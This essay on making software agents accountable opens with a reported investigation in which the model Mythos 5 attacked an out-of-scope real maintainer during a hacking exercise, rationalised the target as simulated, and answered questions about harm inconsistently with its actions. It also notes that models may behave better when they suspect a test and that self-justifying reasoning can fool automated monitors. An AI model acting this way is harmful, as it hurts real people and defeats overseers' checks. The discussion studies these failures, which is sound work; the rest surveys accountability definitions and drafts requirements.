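Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the most serious run in a simulation without internet access. During a long task, a model summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. The investigators took the summary that Mythos 5 would have had just before it submitted the code, and corrected misleading words such as "persona". They also added as many as 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was outside the exercise's authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people.

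With each version of the summary, the investigators let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns and separately asked it whether an attack would be within the exercise's scope and whether it would harm a real person. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 clarifications, it still attacked or prepared to attack in all 25 runs. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. The prohibition mostly worked, but a 12% failure rate would be alarming in a robot that could hurt people.

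Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. But the result depended on how the question was worded. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. An account-taker should therefore ask about the same conduct in several ways before relying on any answer.

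These answers were not strictly accounts, because Mythos 5 was judging an attack it might make rather than explaining one it had made, and the copy that answered was not the one that carried on with the task. The experiment shows that a correct answer about a rule can be a poor guide to whether the model will follow it, though it doesn't show that the model knew it was doing wrong and lied about it.

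It also shows how asking a model about its decision can produce a misleading answer. In the runs where they attacked, the models explicitly considered harm in their reasoning only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. A model asked about harm afterwards could therefore give a judgement it had never made while working. That answer would be useful as advice about what to do next, but false as an account of the earlier decision, because it would imply that the model had considered harm when it had ignored it.

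### Reasons that improved as the attack went on

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification. The most common was that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character, but many human programmers use such assistants. Another was the circular argument that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider. All the invalid justifications favoured the conclusion that would allow the attack to continue.

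The investigators also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, its answers described the maintainer as simulated more and more often. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen during that time and rated it as evidence against any connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and as evidence for a connection in only one.

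Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. They say their evidence for this is indirect, because they don't have the details of how the model was trained. The pattern resembles the defensive bolstering that Tetlock and colleagues found in people who had already taken a position. This suggests that an operator should question a robot early, before it has much to justify.

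Motivated reasoning also causes problems for people who read logs. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's automatic monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning had made its actions look legitimate. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore fail for the same reason as asking the model about its conduct.

Another of their experiments better supports paying attention to stated reasons. They gave eight models 100 invented hacking exercises in which an attack on an outsider was possible. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The last two would score the same on this measure if they were judged only by a log of their actions. But GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that practical obstacles prevented an attack, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful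 or out of scope. If those reasons are even roughly accurate, GPT-5.5 is more likely than Opus 5.5 to attack when the obstacles are gone.

However, the newer Claude models, including Opus 5.5, also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. Their restraint may partly reflect that suspicion, and they might behave worse when they don't expect a test. The investigators also acknowledge that they have no clear way to verify the reasoning or the answers, both of which come from the models under investigation.

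### People reconstruct their reasons too

A defender of software accounts can reply that this standard is unfair, because people also work out their reasons after the event. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. Messner makes a related point about managers who can't say how they reached a good decision. If we accept accounts from such people, it seems inconsistent to reject S1's because the text may not have driven its action.

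The reply succeeds against anyone who demands a complete and accurate description of what caused an action, since hardly any human account would meet that standard. But institutions don't usually accept people's descriptions of their own motives without checking them. A court compares a defendant's story with documents and witness testimony, and the operator checked S1's first excuse with C3.

People's accounts are also useful even without accurate self-knowledge. A minister who publicly gives a reason will find it awkward to ignore that reason next month, so parliament learns something about the minister's future conduct even if the account misdescribes the past. In the replays, the investigators learned little about what Mythos 5 would do from what it said about harm. This comparison is not quite fair, because the copy that acted had made no earlier statement to be consistent with. A fairer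 test would have the same copy answer the question and then continue the task.

Software has a large advantage over people because researchers can rerun its decisions with one fact changed, roughly as Järviniemi and colleagues did 25 times with Mythos 5. It would therefore be reasonable to require only that S1's stated reasons correctly predict what it would have done if the facts had been different, rather than require a full description of its inner workings. Engineers can test whether an agent meets this standard, which most human account-givers never have to meet.

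### What questions would have to add to a log

Questioning S1 could be better than reading its log for two reasons. S1 might have information about its decision that is not in the log, or it might just be good at finding the relevant lines in a long record. Any capable model could do the second, including one that is not biased toward defending S1.

There is some evidence for the first possibility. *Split Personality Training* cites research finding that language models have privileged access to information about themselves. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in its reasoning for only 2% of the invented exercises, but identified this purpose in 45% of its answers when asked afterwards. But the question itself may have prompted the idea, in which case the answers don't show what the model was thinking while it worked.

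Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same record to a different model and asking it the same question. A fuller experiment would use simulated deliveries. The researchers would first rerun each mission many times, changing one fact at a time, to find out what S1's decision depended on. They would then ask investigators to predict how S1 would act if a particular fact changed. The results might look like this:

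| What the investigators can use | Correct predictions if S1 knows more than its log shows | Correct predictions if S1 is only a good reader of its log |
|---|---|---|
| The log | 60% | 60% |
| The log and answers from another model that has read it | 70% | 70% |
| The log and answers from S1 | 85% | 70% |

The figures are invented, but the important comparison is between the last two rows. A gap of 15 percentage points would be good evidence that S1 can contribute something of its own. If there were no gap, the operator could learn as much by questioning the other model.

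The missions should include some in which S1 broke a rule, and the investigators should question it both early and late, since Mythos 5's answers got worse as its attack went on. They should also count false confessions, because a model that tends to agree with its questioner may admit to things it didn't do. If S1's answers improved predictions only for missions that went well, the operator would still have to rely on the log after a failure, which is when people usually demand an account.

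## Do the definitions agree enough to specify a software agent?

An engineer could run that experiment on S1 and still not know whether good answers make it accountable. Bovens would ask who can judge the answers, while Feigenbaum and colleagues would ask only what S1 loses if it breaks a rule. A team can write one specification for S1 only if such definitions have enough in common. Scholars who have counted the definitions give figures that seem to support opposite conclusions about whether they do.

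### The case for a shared core

Schillemans (2013), in *The Public Accountability Review*, collected 210 papers from 40 leading journals in six disciplines: accounting, constitutional law, international relations, political science, psychology and public administration. A paper qualified if it had "accountability" in its title or among its keywords. He found a great variety of definitions, but thought that most of them shared a "minimal consensus" on four points:

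1. Accountability means answering to others who have a legitimate claim in one's work.
2. It is a relationship in which one party performs tasks for others, who may hold it accountable.
3. It looks back at behaviour, including results, finances and compliance with professional standards.
4. It is a process with three phases: information, debate and judgement.

Just over half of the papers (53%) formally defined accountability. About 84 papers (40%) gave a definition that fitted the consensus, about 27 gave a different one and about 99 gave none. About three-quarters of the definitions therefore agreed with the consensus.

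This agreement is more impressive because researchers in these disciplines seldom read one another's work, so they are unlikely to have copied each other's definitions. None of the public administration papers used the psychologists' experiments on accountability. Van Belle and Mayhew (2016), in *What can we learn on public accountability from non-health disciplines*, note that few ideas about accountability have reached public health from other fields.

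However, more than half of the papers came from public administration, and these defined accountability most often, in 60% of cases compared with 24% in international relations. By these percentages, more than 60% of all the definitions came from public administration, where many authors rely on the same few predecessors. Schillemans also derived the four points from the same papers he measured against them, and based the three phases on Mulgan and on his colleague Bovens. A stricter test would apply the four points to papers he had not used. He included no sociology or computing journals, so the count does not cover Garfinkel or the cryptographers.

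Authors who agree on a definition don't always keep to it. Schillemans noticed that some seemed to forget theirs as soon as they had given it, and went on to write about annual reports, inspections or scandals. He suggests adding hyphens so that readers can tell accountability-documents from accountability-mechanisms. In 2008 he and Bovens had described learning as one of three main themes in the field, but he corrected this after his count found only a few papers about it. Cranefield and Oren rely on this theme when they argue that accountability would improve multi-agent systems.

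Later works state the consensus differently. *Public Accountability* (Bovens, Schillemans and Goodin, 2014), the opening chapter of the Oxford handbook, keeps the first three points but replaces the three phases with the claim that accountability has consequences. It also extends the relationship to people who are merely affected by the work. Cranefield and Oren also credit Schillemans with four points, but make behaviour the fourth and list the phases separately. These differences matter more to an engineer than to a scholar, because the engineer has to know whether consequences are compulsory and whether the wounded in zone X may question S1.

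### What the larger counts show

Marcel Kaba found 113 conceptions of accountability in 217 articles on non-governmental organisations. Cranefield and Oren cite this figure and add that the number of competing definitions has risen sharply over time. The count is weaker evidence against a consensus than it seems, because it depends on how different two definitions must be to count separately. For example, one author might define accountability as a charity's duty to explain its spending to donors, and another might include the people it helps as well. Kaba could reasonably count two conceptions, while Schillemans could place both within the consensus.

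Lindberg counted "well over 100" subtypes and usages. He describes no procedure beyond reading a large part of the literature, so nobody could repeat the count. He also counts usages that may conflict alongside subtypes that may be compatible, such as "fiscal accountability" and "legal accountability," which don't contradict each other. He believes almost all the works he cites agree on a core, and he sorts the many kinds of accountability into twelve.

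These counts are good evidence that a reader can't tell from the word alone what an author means, but weak evidence that the meanings have nothing in common. Neither the total of 113 nor the 40% figure shows which elements the definitions share. To find out, two people could independently read a sample of papers from every field that uses the word, including sociology and computing, and record whether each definition requires an account-taker, an explanation, a judgement and a possible consequence.

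### The conceptions side by side

The table applies those questions to ten conceptions.

| Conception | Parties | Trigger | Timing | Content of the account | Consequences | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bovens | Official or organisation; forum | Duty to report, or a question | Past | Information and reasons | Must be possible | The forum can question and judge |
| Lindberg | Someone with discretion; principal | Principal's demand | Past | Information and reasons | For refusing to explain | The principal can compel an answer |
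| Garfinkel | Anyone; people nearby | None needed | Present | The conduct itself | Not specified | Others recognise the conduct |
| Scott and Lyman | Offender; audience | Unexpected conduct | Past | Excuse or justification | Account honoured or refused | The audience accepts it |
| RACI chart | One person per task; account-taker not specified | Assignment | Future | Not specified | Not specified | Every task has one name |
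| Felt accountability | A person; an expected audience | Belief that judgement may come | Future | Reasons prepared in advance | Expected | The person feels answerable |
| Küsters and colleagues | Parties to a protocol; judge | Goal fails | Past | Evidence | Not specified | The judge blames a culprit and nobody innocent |
| Feigenbaum and colleagues | Violator; no account-taker needed | Violation | Past | None needed | Essential | Violators end up worse off |
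| Chopra and Singh | People or organisations | Recognised expectation | Future, then past | Explanation of a violation | Optional | The parties know what each owes |
| Cranefield and colleagues' formula | Software agent; account-taker | Question in scope | Past | Answer with reasons | Not specified | A valid reply arrives in time |

All ten definitions include some expectation that conduct can meet or fail to meet, but every rule creates such an expectation, so this is too little for a specification. Six of them share much more, because in each one party may have to give another its reasons (Bovens, Lindberg, Scott and Lyman, the psychologists, Chopra and Singh, and Cranefield and colleagues). This is close to Schillemans's first point, which now has some support from sociology and computing, fields he didn't sample.

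A designer can add what a definition leaves out. A RACI chart doesn't show who may question the accountable person, so an organisation can name someone. Küsters and colleagues' judge identifies a culprit and leaves the punishment to others, so the same evidence could support a fine, an apology or a new norm.

Contradictions between the definitions are harder to deal with. If S1 automatically lost funds for every late delivery and nobody asked why, it would meet Feigenbaum and colleagues' definition, as long as the loss left it worse off, but it wouldn't meet Bovens's. If S1 answered every question but could lose nothing, it would satisfy Cranefield and colleagues' formula but not Feigenbaum and colleagues' definition. An invented reason that comforted the medical staff could pass Scott and Lyman's test but fail the test in Cranefield and colleagues' formula. Chopra and Singh wouldn't accept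 S1 as an account-giver.

The contradictions also appear in the six disciplines. Political scientists often define accountability as voters' ability to see or guess what a party did in office and reward or punish it. Bovens and colleagues quote such a definition and explain that voters and politicians in a large democracy have little chance to talk, so the power to remove politicians matters more. But an election can punish a government that never explained itself, so this definition is closer to Feigenbaum and colleagues' than to one based on an exchange of reasons. In the same chapter, Bovens and colleagues conclude that most researchers share similar basic notions, although they warn near the start that few of the definitions are fully compatible. Both statements can be true, because two definitions can share a core and still lead to opposite conclusions about a case that has only part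 of that core.

### Looking back and looking ahead

Much of the contradiction in the timing column, seemingly the plainest in the table, disappears when we separate the duty from the conduct it concerns. S1's duty to explain a late delivery began when it accepted the mission, and the operator asked for the explanation after the conduct was over. Chopra and Singh, like RACI charts, describe how such duties begin, whereas Bovens and Schillemans describe the questioning. A specification can include both by stating in advance what S1 will have to explain afterwards.

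Felt accountability is consistent with this too, because people expect any questions about a decision to come after they have made it.

The remaining disagreement is over whether explaining a plan counts as giving an account. Schedler's definition, which Bovens and colleagues quote as an example of the shared core, obliges a party to inform another about its "past or future" actions. This would cover a robot that explained its route before setting off, but Bovens's definition would not. The earlier explanation would have helped the wounded in zone X more, since the operator could have spotted the risk in a two-hour-old map. Engineers should therefore consider requiring explanations of plans whichever definition is right, and can avoid the dispute by calling the requirement plan approval.

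### One concept, several, or any that the client chooses

Lindberg treats accountability as a single classical concept with subtypes, meaning that every defining condition must be present and each subtype adds further conditions. He rejects family resemblance, in which the members of a category have overlapping features but no single feature common to all. In his scheme, financial auditing and parliamentary scrutiny are both fully accountability and differ only in the conditions they add. This suits engineers, who could write the core conditions once and add clauses for each use. However, anything missing a core condition is excluded, so Garfinkel's bus queue and Feigenbaum and colleagues' auctions would need another name.

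Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism, and recommends studying them separately. The two can be very different. According to Bovens and colleagues, the American Syria Accountability Act of 2003 was meant to end several Syrian policies, including what the United States regarded as support for terrorism, not to set up a way for anyone to give an account. Keeping the two separate prevents a common mistake with S1, which is to treat a test that it replies to the operator within a minute as evidence that it treats the people in zone X fairly. That test checks only the mechanism.

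Kacianka and Pretschner (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, argue that computer scientists shouldn't choose between definitions at all. They would leave that debate to sociologists and political scientists and offer ways to implement any definition. To compare definitions, they draw each as a causal model, a diagram in which an arrow means that one thing influences another. Their model for both Lindberg and Bovens has an agent whose action produces an effect, usually through something in between called a mediator. For S1's delay it might be:

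**operator sets the age limit for maps → S1 relies on an old map → supplies arrive late**

Any of the three may affect the supervisor, who is the account-taker. No arrow leads from the supervisor back into the chain, because questioning the operator happens outside the technical system. S1 is only the mediator, because Kacianka and Pretschner accept only people and legal entities, such as companies, as agents. Their model for RACI has no account-taker. It adds the accountable person who gives the worker the task, and the people consulted and informed.

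They test the method on an accident in 2018, in which a self-driving test car developed by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car would have avoided her if its software, its emergency brake or its safety driver had acted. With ∨ for "or", that is

avoid = software ∨ brake ∨ driver.

In the accident all three were false. If we change "driver" to true, "avoid" becomes true as well, so the driver's inaction was a cause of the crash. In a car that gives the driver no controls, the formula is only

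avoid = software ∨ brake,

and changing what the driver does makes no difference. The driver couldn't have caused that crash and so couldn't be accountable for it. Kacianka and Pretschner point out that a manufacturer may prefer the car with controls, because someone else might then take the blame.

This method is good for ruling people out and for deciding which data a system needn't store, but less good for telling definitions apart. Lindberg's and Bovens's definitions have the same diagram, although they differ on sanctions. Kacianka and Pretschner distinguish them by saying that Bovens requires regular reports and Lindberg requires answers on demand, but Bovens's seven conditions include no timetable.

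Even if a system offers every definition, someone still has to choose one. Kacianka and Pretschner observe that a system could provide felt accountability without any means of checking people, as long as they believe that someone might check. A dummy speed camera would be enough. Under Bovens's definition, nobody would be accountable to a dummy camera, so a client who wants to satisfy both definitions needs a real camera.

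Lindberg's structure seems the most practical for a specification, though Bovens's separation suggests limits to what the tests can prove. The causal models are most useful afterwards, for checking whether a proposed account-giver could have changed the outcome.

### Borrowing Bovens

Many AI researchers have in effect already chosen Bovens's definition. Maranke Wieringa's review found that work on algorithmic accountability typically follows it, and two later works do the same.

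Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, says an agent is accountable to a forum that can request information from it, discuss that information and impose a sanction. He finds all three in the Magna Carta of 1215, under which any four of 25 elected barons could bring a complaint to the king, and the barons could use force if the king didn't put things right. Kun's model of the process starts with delegating a task to an AI, continues through request, response, debate, judgement and sanction, and ends with updating the AI.

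Kun changes Bovens's definition in two ways. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, but Kun writes that without a sanction there is no accountability. Kun also adds updates, so the process concerns the future as well as the past. He is less clear than Bovens about who gives the account. He complains that people can't question or sanction today's AI, as if the AI were the account-giver, but elsewhere he has the forum question a responsible party about the AI.

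Tools that researchers build from the definition tend to leave out debate. Kun compares his model with a seven-stage account of AI auditing based on 435 tools. He matches its stages to most of his own, but it has no explicit stage for debate or for updating the AI.

Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability in applications built on large language models, selected from 4,512 search results. They too begin with Bovens's relation between an actor and a forum, but their working definition makes accountability a capacity of a whole system and adds traceability. They define it as the "structured capacity of a sociotechnical system" to identify responsible actors, make them justify their choices, keep outputs traceable, and allow oversight, correction and redress.

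They report that Bovens's relation dominates among the studies that define the term, but they didn't count definitions, so nobody can compare this with Schillemans's 40%. They also found that the studies agree on what accountability is but not on how to measure it, and a specification needs those measurements. Benchmarks for language models test for errors, bias and security weaknesses, but none of the eight they list tests whether human oversight is effective or whether a failure leads to redress.

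This borrowing isn't independent evidence that the fields share a concept, because the definitions come from the same source. We learn more about the concept when psychologists and accountants arrive at similar definitions without reading each other than when two AI papers cite Bovens.

Engineers can agree on a definition without that kind of evidence, though, just as railway companies could agree on a track width without first discovering the correct one. If everyone who built relief robots adopted Bovens's seven conditions, an operator would know what to expect of each robot. But a convention works only if people don't change it, and a robot built to Kun's version needs sanctions that a robot built to Chaturvedi and colleagues' version may not have.

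### A draft specification for S1

The international standard for requirements engineering, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), usually known by its number, 29148, covers the characteristics of single requirements and those of whole sets. Modern Requirements, a company that writes about the standard, counts nine for a single requirement. INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering, also has nine. These matter most for S1:

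- **Necessary:** the system needs what the requirement asks for.
- **Appropriate:** it suits the person or thing it applies to.
- **Unambiguous:** all its intended readers interpret it in the same way.
- **Singular:** it states one thing.
- **Feasible:** the system can meet it at an acceptable risk.
- **Verifiable:** someone can check whether the system meets it.

A set of requirements should also be consistent, which means that none of them conflict or overlap.

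A first draft might copy the scholars' own words:

- S1 shall answer to those with a legitimate claim in its work.
- S1 shall keep a sufficiently complete record of relevant information.
- S1 shall explain and justify its conduct.
- Account-takers shall be able to question S1.
- Account-takers shall reach a judgement.

Every line fails as a requirement. Two testers could disagree about who has a "legitimate" claim. "Sufficient" and "relevant" are both on INCOSE's list of words to avoid, although Cranefield and Oren use both ideas to describe the record an accountable program must keep. "Explain and justify" puts two requirements in one line. "Shall be able to" leaves open what S1 must do when a question arrives. The last line places no requirement on S1, so S1's engineers could do nothing to meet it.

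A second draft replaces these phrases with actions and invented numbers. It leaves out consequences because the definitions contradict each other on them.

| Requirement | Can a tester verify it? | What must the fleet decide? | Conflict with two account-takers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. While in radio contact, S1 shall reply within 60 seconds to each question from a listed account-taker on a listed subject. | Yes, by asking and timing | Who and what is on the lists | Yes, if one forbids S1 to tell the other |
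| 2. S1 shall copy its record of each route decision to the fleet's archive within one minute of radio contact. | Yes, by comparing the archive with a simulated mission | Which facts a record contains | Yes, if one wants data deleted |
| 3. S1 shall name in each reply the smallest group of facts that, if different, would have changed the decision. | Yes, by rerunning the mission | How many reruns must confirm it | No |
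| 4. S1 shall name in each reply the norm it applied. | Yes, but not whether the norm was a good one | Whether following that norm is a good enough reason | No |
| 5. S1 shall accept follow-up questions for 24 hours from its first reply. | Yes, by asking in the last hour | How long is long enough | No |
| 6. The account-taker shall record a judgement within seven days of S1's last reply. | Yes, but the test is of a person | The standard for judging S1 | Yes, if the judgements demand opposite changes |

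The second requirement specifies how to build S1. INCOSE advises against this unless there is a reason, and here the reason is that the record has to outlast S1. The phrase "within one minute of radio contact" keeps the requirement feasible if an earthquake has destroyed the transmitters along the route.

The third uses the phrase "group of facts" because of a problem that Kacianka and Pretschner illustrate with a car crash. Alice is texting and Bob drives through a red light. If Alice had put her phone away, Bob would still have caused the crash, so a test that changes only her behavior would wrongly clear her. The same problem could arise when S1 has a delivery of priority 3 and a map two hours old. Either fact is enough for the norm to rule out a mapping mission, so changing only one would not change the decision. S1 therefore has to name both facts, and the tester has to change both.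 If S1 runs on a language model, its decisions may vary between identical runs, so the fleet must also set how often the decision has to change.

The fourth requirement comes closest to what policy scholars mean by justification, but a tester can check only part of it. The simulator can show that S1 named the norm it applied and applied it correctly, but not that a one-day limit was sensible after an earthquake. Judging that requires a local standard, as does deciding what goes on the lists and in a record. Cranefield and Oren accept this for records, where they think there may be no provably correct choice and organisations may have to set norms. The specification can reasonably leave these standards to local decision-makers, just as a law can require drivers to obey the posted speed limit and leave each town to put up the signs.

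The sixth belongs in a separate specification for the people who run the fleet. Without it, S1 could answer perfectly and nobody might read its answers. Engineers can therefore meet only part of the core of accountability, however well they build S1.

### When the operator and a doctor both ask

Suppose a doctor in zone X joins the operator on the list of account-takers. Mulgan, whom Bovens and colleagues cite, holds that people can demand an account because someone acts on their behalf (ownership) or because the conduct affects their rights or interests. The operator has a claim on the first ground because S1 carries out the operator's missions, and the doctor has one on the second because patients got worse while S1 was stuck.

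Most of S1's duties still hold after the addition. S1 can give the operator and the doctor the same facts and name the same norm, even if the operator finds the norm a good reason and the doctor finds it a terrible one. Their different judgements of the same honest reply don't make the specification inconsistent.

A conflict arises when the operator and the doctor want different things done with the information. S1's record of meeting C3 might include details of the casualties C3 was going to rescue. The operator may want those details kept for 30 days in case of an inquiry, while the doctor may want them deleted as soon as the patients are safe. S1 can't satisfy both. It also can't answer the doctor's question about the first lost hour if the operator has forbidden it to mention the rescue.

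The problem is worse when people demand opposite remedies. After the delay, the operator could order S1 to wait for a fresh map before every urgent delivery, while the doctor could insist that it leave at once. Koppell described ICANN's struggle with conflicting demands like these, but a robot can't meet with the people making them to settle the conflict.

The fleet could rank its account-takers so that the operator always takes priority. This makes the set consistent, but the operator could then end the doctor's right by objecting. It would be better to use Lindberg's idea that an account-giver answers for a particular domain. The operator could question S1 about routes and norms, and the doctor could question it about what it delivered and when. A late delivery falls into both domains, so the fleet also needs a rule that anyone on the list may question S1 but only the operator may change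 its norms, which would give the doctor roughly the position of an ombudsman.

### Passing the tests and failing the definition

Systems engineers use verification to ask, in INCOSE's words, "Did we build it right?" and validation to ask whether they are building the right thing. Even if S1 passed every test in the table, a scholar who believes accountability requires sanctions could still say the engineers had built the wrong thing.

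For some scholars, one more requirement would be enough:

- **For Lindberg:** S1 shall remain in the depot while any reply is overdue.
- **For Bovens:** the operator shall have the authority to suspend S1's permission to choose its own routes after an adverse judgement.
- **For Schedler:** the operator shall have the authority to punish S1 for violating its duties.

An engineer can test the first requirement by withholding a reply and trying to send S1 on a mission. The other two concern the operator's authority, so testing them would mean checking the fleet's rules as well as the software. Schedler's requirement also needs a local decision about what counts as punishing a robot.

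Garfinkel's sense of the word needs a different addition that is also compatible with the draft, a display that lets bystanders tell what S1 is doing. Feigenbaum and colleagues require only that breaking a rule leads to a loss, so a team that adopted their definition could replace all six requirements with an automatic penalty instead of adding to them. The operator would then have no right to learn why the supplies were late.
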